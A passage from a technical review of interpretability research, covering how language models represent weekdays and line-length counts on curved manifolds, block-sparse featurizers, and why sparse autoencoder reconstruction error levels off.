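Whether the weekdays are presence-coding or value-coding is a separate question. A value-coding circle should have meaningful positions between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time:

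- Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- Moving the activation vector halfway around the ring towards the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.
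- When the researchers moved an early layer's activation vector steadily around the ring, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring of days is closer to seven separate states than to a continuous scale. This is consistent with features that each mark the presence of a single day and that the statistics of text have arranged in a circle. They caution that output scores for the names of the days explain part of the step-like pattern, and that colours or other continuous concepts may behave differently.

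### Extension or replacement

The correlation account is best seen as an extension of superposition. It still involves more features than dimensions, overlapping directions, and a decoder that recovers the values, often with a ReLU, but it drops the assumption that interference is always noise. It also answers part of the placement argument by showing how ordinary one-dimensional features can end up in an ordered circle. Apollo Research thought later layers probably use that order, but the correlation account doesn't show that they do.

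The circle can also be explained without superposition. Karkada and colleagues' derivation produces a circle even when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are words, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the cause. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment with 12 features, by contrast, the circle disappeared once every feature could have its own dimension. The results differ because word embeddings are trained to match co-occurrence, which makes related words overlap however many dimensions there are, whereas the autoencoder is trained to recover each word separately.

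Language models are trained to do neither, so comparing models of different widths would be informative. If the circles come from superposition, they should fade as layers widen, provided the number of features does not grow too. In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, the months became nearly perpendicular as the layer widened, while the Roman numerals were still arranged in order. This suggests that frequent words should separate first.

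The direct evidence for helpful interference comes from small autoencoders that represent single words as features and use the same weights to store and read them. Prieto and colleagues reproduced the clusters and circles with another text collection and in a two-layer transformer, but they trained that transformer to list the words that had appeared so far, which is also a form of reconstruction. They cannot yet fully explain mathematically when helpful interference outweighs filtering. For large language models, the match between predicted and observed shapes shows that co-occurrence could produce the circles. It does not show that interference between related features helps the next layer read those features.

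## Quantities that a model stores along a curve

The calendar circles may be just a by-product of which words occur together. The number of characters in a line of text is a clearer case of a stored quantity, because a model has to compute it and then use it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traces how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

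### Counting characters

A lot of training text, such as source code and court rulings, breaks its lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model needs the length of the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word. Its input is a sequence of token numbers, which don't encode how many characters each token has. In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". That word takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. In a matching sentence, the next word is "tin", which fits. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

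Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, a bit like a helix, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A single direction, with longer vectors for longer lines, therefore doesn't fully describe how the model stores the count, even though a linear probe predicts the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985.

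Two interventions show that the model uses this curve:

- The researchers removed the curve's main dimensions from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.
- In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different one. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

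Removing dimensions can also damage other features that share them. Gurnee and colleagues think this matters less here because the count is active on most tokens, which makes its dimensions harder to share. The narrow effect on line breaks supports this view.

A helix only approximates the curve, however. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared representations of character counts from 20 to 300 with a fixed helix, which explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the base model. Removing the helix's dimensions had little effect at the usual line widths but increased the error for wider lines.

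### Why a curve works better than a line

One advantage of a curve is that it can keep neighbouring values distinguishable with shorter vectors than a straight line needs. Suppose a model stores 150 counts, and neighbouring counts must be at least δ apart for later layers to distinguish them. On a straight line centred on zero, the longest vector has a length of about 75δ. On a circle, every vector can have a length of 24δ. In six dimensions, a closed curve can wind once around one plane, twice around a second and three times around a third, and its vectors need a length of only about 11δ. Shorter vectors matter because transformers repeatedly rescale their activation vectors, which limits what a model can gain from making some of them very long.

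Giving each count its own dimension would separate the counts even better, but it would use 150 dimensions. It would also handle errors badly, because the vector for 41 would be no closer to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 140.

Ideally, each count's vector would resemble its neighbours and be perpendicular to the rest. Squeezing such a pattern into a few dimensions produces ripples. If the counts form a closed loop in five equally weighted dimensions, the cosine similarity between two counts separated by an angle t around the loop is

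(1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t) / 5.

This is 1 for identical counts, −0.2 a quarter of the way around and +0.2 halfway around. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar alternation in the model and describe it as a kind of interference. It differs from interference between independent features because a line can't have both 40 and 80 characters. The contributions from those two counts are therefore never summed, and the model only has to distinguish one count from the other.

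A curve also makes comparisons easier. An attention head, which draws information from earlier tokens, multiplies the activation vectors at two tokens by learned matrices and takes the inner product of the results as a score. It draws most from the tokens with the highest scores. The model stores the width of previous lines at their line breaks, on a curve similar to the one for the current count.

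Suppose the model stored both numbers along a line. The inner product of count i and width k would be proportional to ik, which keeps rising with i and so gives no signal when the two are close. On a circle, where i and k sit at angles θᵢ and θₖ, a head can rotate the count by an angle α. The inner product is then

cos(θᵢ + α − θₖ),

which peaks when the count is a fixed number of characters short of the width, whatever the width is.

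Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the layer's activations, the cosine similarity between count and width vectors is at most about 0.25. After one head's matrices transform the vectors, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the width is slightly greater than the count. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

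Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. On real data, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. Inserting it into the aluminum example drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect.

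### One curve, many latents

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through a dictionary of 10 million latents, which they trained using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the latents track the character count. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most counts, two are active together, and mixing neighbouring latents in different proportions rebuilds the whole curve with only slight kinks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar latents in open models and reported that automatic labels often leave out their role in counting.

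Engels and colleagues expected the same of their calendar circles, because training penalises active latents. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) conjectured that autoencoders place latents along curves in this way, and that this causes much of feature splitting.

The number of latents is therefore a poor measure of how many quantities a model stores. Here, one quantity, a count, occupies six dimensions and yields ten latents. Ten directions in six dimensions must overlap, and the count roughly determines how active each latent is. So the ten latents could meet both conditions for superposition, with more features than dimensions, even though they all describe the same number.

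This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that, since autoencoders extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, those features must overlap. If curves filled a layer of 4,096 dimensions without overlapping, and the dictionary had ten latents for every six dimensions, it would have about 6,800 latents. To have millions, it would need to divide each curve much more finely, or the layer would need to hold overlapping features.

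Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same object, but consider the curve simpler. They call the extra effort of understanding many small pieces a "complexity tax". But they needed the latents to find the curve. Their early attempts with probes failed because they did not know which quantities to look for.

### Distances along the curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. Years form a line, for instance, and hues form a circle. When a feature is present, it adds ρv to the activation vector, where ρ is how strongly the feature is present and v is a vector of length 1 that depends on the feature's value. In the ordinary linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a single fixed v.

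Their first assumption is that values and vectors correspond one to one, without jumps. A line of values then becomes a curve, and a circle of values becomes a loop, however much either bends. This shape is called a representation manifold.

They also assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance s between them, as g(s²). The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small s, the vectors are therefore about s√(−2g′(0)) apart. Every small step is stretched by the same factor, so

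length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length between the values.

If both assumptions hold, researchers can read distances between values from the length of the curve, even if the curve twists through many dimensions.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, but later years are further apart. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the curve and distances between the transformed years had a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The correlation was 0.97 for dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model. The evidence for colours was weaker.

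These results are stronger evidence for the order of the values than for the distances between them. Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithmic scale after ordinary years failed the test, and being free to choose the scale makes a good fit easier. For the dates and colours, they also had to discard most dimensions first, although some of the discarded dimensions contained clear structure.

### Curves that add up

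A layer stores more than one quantity at a time. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, says that a layer represents several concepts in superposition if its activation vector is

h = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η,

where zᵢ is the value of concept i, φᵢ(zᵢ) is the corresponding point on its manifold, and η contains everything else. This definition asks for less than the one by Prieto and colleagues. The manifolds don't have to overlap, and no decoder has to recover the values. A model that gave every manifold its own perpendicular subspace would still qualify.

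Modell's method for finding one of these manifolds, the Manifold Probe, extends the linear probe. An ordinary probe measures how well a linear readout predicts the year. The Manifold Probe finds the smooth function of the year that a linear readout can predict best, then the best one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression finds the direction that goes with each function, and the functions and directions together trace out the curve. The theory assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation vector, which is doubtful for songs because a song's genre is related to when it came out.

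Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b's representations of 29,503 songs, films and books. The release year was among the most predictable functions, and the probe also found functions that roughly separate the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, the probe found functions that pick out many of the states.

To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell added a large multiple of the vector for a target year at the last token of a title, then asked the model for the release date. Across 1,400 works, this made answers close to the target more likely. It worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 on. The success rate depended heavily on the target year. The experiment shows that the model uses information about time along this curve, but it does not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line.

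### Blocks instead of single directions

The Manifold Probe needs labelled examples of a known quantity. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) looks for manifolds without labels, using block-sparse featurizers. These resemble sparse autoencoders but group the dictionary's directions into blocks of b directions. Only a few blocks are active for each input, and the coordinates inside an active block can vary freely. The length of the coordinate vector shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the block shows the concept's value. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder can represent such variation together, but the autoencoder has no way to group them as one feature.

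On artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of a shape's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for a sparse autoencoder. This data matched the assumptions behind the blocks. For DINOv3, a large vision model, nobody knows the true features. Larger blocks always reconstruct its activations better, so Fel and colleagues instead compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation vector to a fixed accuracy. With k of G blocks active, the total is

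log₂(number of ways to choose k blocks from G) + coordinates + residual + dictionary,

where the last three terms are the bits for the active blocks' coordinates, the part they fail to rebuild, and this vector's share of the cost of the dictionary.

Blocks save bits mainly because there are fewer active items to identify. Identifying ten active blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an autoencoder of the same size with single directions has 30 active latents out of 3,000, and identifying them takes 239 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but add more coordinates. With an allowed error of 20 per cent of the variance, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. Blocks with two to four dimensions did best. Blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

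Part of this advantage comes from the coding scheme, which encodes the autoencoder's active latents as if they were unrelated. A code that accounted for which latents tend to be active together would shrink the advantage, but it would rely on the same grouping that is built into blocks.

Fel and colleagues also revisited a known family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, each of which detects curved lines at certain orientations. Autoencoder latents divide the orientations more finely than the neurons do, but one block covers all of them. Within this block, orientation traces loops that wind once, twice and three times in different planes. These loops account for 89 per cent of the block's variance.

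Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, found that blocks have some of the same faults as latents. They built artificial data from 128 features, half of them curved, and matched each feature to its best block. The average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for a sparse autoencoder and 0.65 when they grouped its latents after training. Some features split across two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features, and some blocks absorbed up to three straight features. A new rule for choosing blocks reduced the splitting, but in two real vision models most features were spread over several blocks, so counting blocks is not a reliable way to count features either.

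Most of this evidence comes from vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly, where concepts may be hierarchical or unfold over time.

### Regions instead of directions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), an earlier study by Fel and others, proposes instead that concepts in the vision model DINO are regions around typical examples, called archetypes. Each activation would then be a sum of points from several convex polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as triangles or cubes. Each point is a weighted average of its polytope's corners. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum.

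When a feature is a direction, a longer vector always means more of it, but a polytope is bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leaves the region the model normally uses. The proposal also makes concepts harder to recover. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments but also of two triangles, so a hexagonal set of activations could have come from either. The study therefore argues that researchers can't identify concepts from one layer's activations alone. It describes its evidence for the proposal as preliminary.

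### Which version of superposition survives

The character count contradicts the claim that every feature is one direction whose length gives the feature's value. A single direction predicts the count well, but the heads that detect the end of a line work by rotating a curve. Treating each range of counts as a separate feature could save the claim, but the standard account doesn't explain the order of these features, just as it doesn't explain the order of the weekdays.

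These results are compatible with a broader version of superposition, in which each feature can have several dimensions and share them with other features. Fel and colleagues note that a layer can keep the active features fully separate only if their dimensions add up to no more than m, the number of dimensions in the layer. If each feature has six dimensions, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can keep at most 682 active features fully separate. As in the usual argument from sparsity, it could store many more in total if most were inactive at any one time.

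There is little evidence that manifolds in trained models share dimensions in this way. The character count is active on most tokens, so it is a poor candidate for sharing, and the two quantities that decide a line break are nearly perpendicular. Modell's definition does not require overlap, and the artificial data sets were built to have it. Some dictionaries have more blocks than a layer could hold separately, but this doesn't establish sharing, because researchers choose the number of blocks and one feature can take up several. To show sharing convincingly, researchers would have to find independent quantities that together need more than m dimensions, and show that a decoder can recover each of them.

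## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder's residual is e = h − ĥ, where h is the original activation vector and ĥ is its reconstruction. Researchers usually report the residual's size as the fraction of variance unexplained, or 1 − R². If activation vectors were only sparse sums of feature directions, a large enough dictionary could contain every direction. The residual should then shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows, provided the autoencoder can use as many latents at once as there are active features. In practice, it shrinks more and more slowly and seems to level off well above zero.

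### Larger dictionaries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Their autoencoders keep only the k largest latents on each input, so k is set in advance. For a dictionary of n latents, the error followed

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B(k) does not. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need this constant, but adding it substantially improved the fit. With k = 128, their coefficients give an α of about 0.22 and a B of about 0.18. For 16 million latents, the formula then predicts an error of 0.23, about three quarters of which comes from B.

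Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used public dictionaries with about 60 active latents per input. Shi and colleagues give the fitted fraction of variance unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317).

This is 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.25 for 131,072, and still 0.19 for a billion.

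Unused latents make some dictionaries smaller than they look. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but about 65 per cent never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. All three dictionaries in the paper explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of unused latents to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary, so unused latents are unlikely to explain the constant in their fit.

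The residual also affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the reconstructions from their largest dictionary, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Why the floor is an extrapolation

The constant, or floor, is extrapolated to dictionaries far larger than any that researchers have trained, so it depends on the formula they fit. A part of the activation vector that autoencoders learn very slowly can look constant over the range of sizes tested.

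Gao and colleagues showed how slow this can be by training autoencoders on random 768-dimensional vectors from a Gaussian distribution, which have no features to find. The error fell with dictionary size n roughly as n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.26) for activation vectors of a similar width from GPT-2 small. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as large for GPT-2 small and about 34 million times as large for the random vectors.

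Unstructured noise is hard to reconstruct because it can point in any direction. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given noise vector captures only about 2 per cent of that vector's squared length. Doubling the number of directions adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

If part of an activation vector behaves like this noise, the error on that part falls by only 15 per cent as the dictionary grows from 16,384 latents to a million. Someone fitting a curve over this range could easily treat that error as a constant, even though it would eventually reach zero. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain a spectrum of components, some more structured than others. The true error curve could then be a sum of many power laws, with the slowest-falling ones producing an apparent floor.

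Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with a single active latent, by having a direction for every possible vector. Such a dictionary would be useless for finding features, but the constant is therefore not a mathematical limit, and *The Geometric Wall* (2026) is wrong, taken literally, to describe it as variance that no dictionary can capture with a given number of active latents.

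### The predictable part of the residual

Engels and colleagues tested whether the residual e can be predicted from the activation vector h. They fitted a matrix that maps h to e on 150,000 activation vectors and tested it on 97,000 others. The average R² across coordinates ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the dictionary. A linear readout also predicted the residual's squared length, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95.

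Missing features would produce this result. Suppose a dictionary contains every feature direction except one, w, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. If the autoencoder handles the other features correctly, the residual is fw, where f is the missing feature's value. Multiplying h by the matrix wwᵀ also gives fw, so it predicts the residual perfectly. When the missing direction overlaps with others, the prediction is less accurate.

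Missing features are not the only possible source, however. Engels and colleagues model the activation vector as a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense component, which cannot be described by a few directions at a time. The residual is then

e = missing features + dense component + introduced error,

where the introduced error comes from estimating the learned features imperfectly. A dense component with its own set of dimensions would be just as linearly predictable as a missing feature. Introduced error should be harder to predict because the encoder is non-linear.

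The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part, as a share of the variance of h, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active latents was fixed. It seemed to fall somewhat in other layers, but there were few dictionaries to compare. The fitted floor for Gemma 2 9B is higher than the unpredictable part. If both trends continue, some predictable error will remain however large the dictionary becomes. In Engels and colleagues' model, this remainder comes from the dense component.

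They checked this reasoning on artificial data whose composition they knew. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sparse sums by construction, and passed them through the autoencoder again with some latents removed. They added noise to the input to represent a dense component and noise to the output to represent introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed when they used sums of random directions instead of real latents. It therefore depends on how the directions are arranged, and nobody knows whether the missing features are arranged like the learned ones.

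Engels and colleagues also trained one new autoencoder on the predictable part of a residual and another on the unpredictable part. The first left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the second left 59 per cent. Latents from the predictable part also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences fit the idea that the predictable part contains more missing features, but they are small.

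### What could cause the floor

The candidate causes predict different things about the residual:

| Cause | Effect of a larger dictionary | Linearly predictable from h |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Residual keeps falling | Mostly |
| Shrinkage of latent values | Little change | Yes, pointing along h |
| Curved features | Residual falls, slowly for features with many dimensions | Mostly not |
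| Dense component | Almost no change | Yes, if it has its own dimensions |

In Claude 3 Sonnet, rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own latent. Suppose the feature with the r-th largest contribution to variance contributes in proportion to r^(−1.26). A dictionary that has learned the top n features then leaves out variance proportional to n^(−0.26), the sum of the remaining contributions. A long tail of rare features can therefore explain the part of the residual that keeps shrinking as a power law, but not a part that stays constant however large the dictionary gets.

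The limit on active latents complicates this. If more features are active than the autoencoder can use at once, learning another rare feature helps only when it displaces something less useful. This could be happening, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most autoencoders have too few active latents. In Gao and colleagues' fit, raising the number of active latents, k, from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.18. Much larger values of k don't settle the matter, because the fit breaks down as k approaches the layer's width. With that many active latents, an autoencoder can rebuild activation vectors well without finding sparse features.

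The standard penalty on the sum of absolute values makes an autoencoder underestimate its latents, an effect called shrinkage. If this made every reconstruction 10 per cent too short without changing its direction, the residual would have a tenth of the length of h and so only 1 per cent of its squared length, far below the floor. Reconstructions of Gemma's activations are about 10 per cent too short, but the predicted residual has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with h. If shrinkage were the main cause, the similarity would be close to 1.

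A reconstruction can be too short without shrinkage. If it misses a fifth of a vector's squared length in directions perpendicular to the rest, it will be about 10 per cent too short. The strongest evidence against shrinkage as the explanation is that Gao and colleagues' autoencoders don't use the penalty that causes shrinkage, yet still have an error floor.

A better encoder doesn't remove the unexplained variance either. When Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but chose the active latents with a slower, iterative method, the total fell by 3 to 5 per cent and the unpredictable part barely changed.

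**Curved features.** A larger dictionary can approximate a curve more closely. For a circle with n evenly spaced latents, one of them active at a time, the average squared error is about π²/(3n²) times the squared radius. Ten latents leave an error of about 3 per cent, and twenty leave less than 1 per cent. Simple curves therefore don't set a minimum error, as long as larger dictionaries devote more latents to them.

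Features with more dimensions are harder to cover with latents. If the directions of a feature vary smoothly in D independent ways, the spacing between n latents shrinks as n^(−1/D) and the squared error as n^(−2/D). With D = 8, the error exponent is −0.25, close to the one for GPT-2 small. With D = 50, it is −0.04, the same as for Gaussian noise. We could not tell a smooth feature with 50 dimensions from noise using the scaling curve alone.

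A dense component fits the observations best, since it would barely shrink as dictionaries grow and could still be linearly predictable. But it is defined mainly by what autoencoders fail to learn. The Gaussian control shows that noise could produce an apparent floor, but it doesn't show that activation vectors contain noise. A dense component could also carry information the model needs.

Autoencoders do learn some dense structure. In Gao and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active latents, which fire on about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens, track a token's position in the text. A property that is nearly always present but lies along one direction needs only one active latent. Dense structure that spreads over many dimensions is harder to capture, because rebuilding it would take many latents on every input.

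A dense component would mean that activation vectors are not entirely sparse sums, but other features could still be in superposition. If 100 active features each add a vector of length 1 in a random direction to a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference is about 0.16. A dense component that made up a fifth of the total squared length and spread evenly over all dimensions would add noise of about 0.08. Thresholds high enough to filter out the interference would probably filter out this noise too.

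### Why overlap does not imply a floor

Packing d features into m dimensions does not by itself make the floor unavoidable. The lower bound on the features' total squared overlap means that some interference always remains, but this bound concerns linear readouts of the feature values, whereas the residual measures the autoencoder's error in rebuilding the activation vector h. If an autoencoder finds the correct values and directions, the sum of the directions weighted by those values is exactly h, however much the directions overlap. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, for example, a ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly, so the residual is zero despite the overlap.

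The bound also gives no information about the effect of dictionary size. Shi and colleagues note that the number of features d and the width m are properties of the model, so training a larger dictionary changes neither. Overlap could still contribute to the residual indirectly by making it harder for an encoder to choose the right latents. That would be introduced error, and showing that it never disappears would require a separate argument about non-linear encoders.

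### Variance is not importance

The fraction of variance unexplained weights each part of the activation vector by its size. On average, size is a reasonable guide to a part's effect on the model's behaviour. When Engels and colleagues restored either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the residual, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. But size can also overstate or understate a part's effect. Braun and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's behaviour beyond the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

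A small component can also have a large effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and others looked for directions that make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to say particular words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activation vector would affect how likely the model is to produce that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get one direction per token.

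They then got a vector for each concept by asking the model to "Tell me about" it and subtracting the average activation vector for 100 other concepts from the resulting activation vector. They split this vector into a sparse sum of 16 token directions and a remainder. The token directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced one part of the activation vector for the chosen item with the same part of the vector for another item, such as rugby in place of soccer. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent. The remainder's effect disappeared when they held the activations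 along the relevant token directions fixed in all layers, which suggests that the remainder had worked by changing those activations.

The researchers rescaled every change to the same length, so these percentages do not compare the two components at their natural sizes. A component with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the concept vector's length, while the remainder has about 97 per cent. Rescaling therefore strengthened the small component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the small component has far more effect for its length, but not that it has more effect in normal operation.

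The task also favors the token directions, because the researchers selected them for their influence on the words a model produces. The remainder may matter more for other tasks. When the researchers suppressed the token directions, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the choice of 16 directions is somewhat arbitrary. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

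The study did not test whether an autoencoder's reconstruction preserves the small component, so it doesn't show that important information ends up in the residual. Its findings still mean that a low residual doesn't rule this out, because an autoencoder that explained 90 per cent of the variance could, in principle, lose all of a component this size.

### Separating missing features from dense structure

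Engels and colleagues trained only one new autoencoder on the predictable part of a residual. A better test would be to train a series of them, from small to very large, on that part and on Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations but no sparse features. If the error fell at the same slow rate on both, the autoencoders would have found no more sparse structure in the residual than in the Gaussian data. If it fell much faster on the residual, there would be features left to learn.

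This test could miss features that are very rare in the training data. Researchers could therefore repeat it on text about one narrow subject, where some of those features are common. If missing features cause the floor, a dictionary with the same size and number of active latents should get well below it on such text. A dense component present in all text should remain.

However, features that vary in many dimensions could still be mistaken for noise. The same series should therefore include dictionaries made of blocks, each of which can represent several dimensions together. If blocks reduced the error where single directions had not, the residual would contain structured features that are not single directions. Removing each newly found feature from the model's activations would then show whether the model uses it.

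## Whether the success of sparse autoencoders is evidence for superposition

Much of the case for superposition in language models rests on the success of sparse autoencoders, although they miss part of each activation vector. A layer has a few thousand dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder with many times more latents reconstructs the layer's activation vectors fairly well, using only a few latents at a time. Many latents each seem to respond to one recognisable thing, and changing their values can change the model's behaviour accordingly. If each latent is a feature of the model, the model has far more features than dimensions.

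That last step is an assumption, since latents can be interpretable and useful without matching the model's features one to one. The method also relies on the assumption that activation vectors are sparse sums of directions, so its success is evidence for superposition only if it would probably have failed on a model without superposition.

### From word senses to Claude 3 Sonnet

Arora and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings in 2018. An ambiguous word such as "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They used sparse coding, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder, to recover the senses. They learned about 2,000 directions for embeddings with 300 dimensions and rebuilt each word's vector from at most five of them. The directions used for an ambiguous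 word tended to match its senses.

This showed that a dictionary larger than the space can separate meanings that share a vector. It is weaker evidence that a shortage of dimensions causes the meanings to share one. A word's embedding reflects an average over the contexts in which the word appears, so it would add the word's senses together no matter how many dimensions it had.

In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries with millions of latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Some latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to sarcasm or errors in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionaries only on text. The researchers reported that they could use latents to steer the model in ways that fit their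 interpretations of those latents, but said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the latents capture the model's computations.

A steering experiment usually tests one latent at a time. It can show that the model responds to changes along that latent's direction, but not whether the direction is a separate feature or a mixture of several. Steering also doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that even simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders do.

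### Dictionaries with random parts

If the usual tests measure whether a dictionary has found real features, a dictionary that is partly random should do badly on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of partly random dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions:

- In one, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values, and only the encoder learned when to activate each latent.
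- In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the last, the encoder's directions stayed random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds could learn.

Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time. The probing test measures how well the single most useful latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

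| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were close too. One language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The second model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initial values.

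The study's abstract says that the random baselines "match" fully trained dictionaries. This is somewhat overstated because it uses the best baseline for each test. The baseline with a fixed decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did much worse on editing, where the best score, 0.73, came from a baseline whose decoder could move and which did worse on probing. Full training also did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on these two tests, and in every comparison of variance explained. In a later layer, all the dictionaries scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

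The decoder that stayed near its random start is also not entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary almost certainly doesn't contain a given feature's exact direction, but each latent can still move a long way towards a feature's direction.

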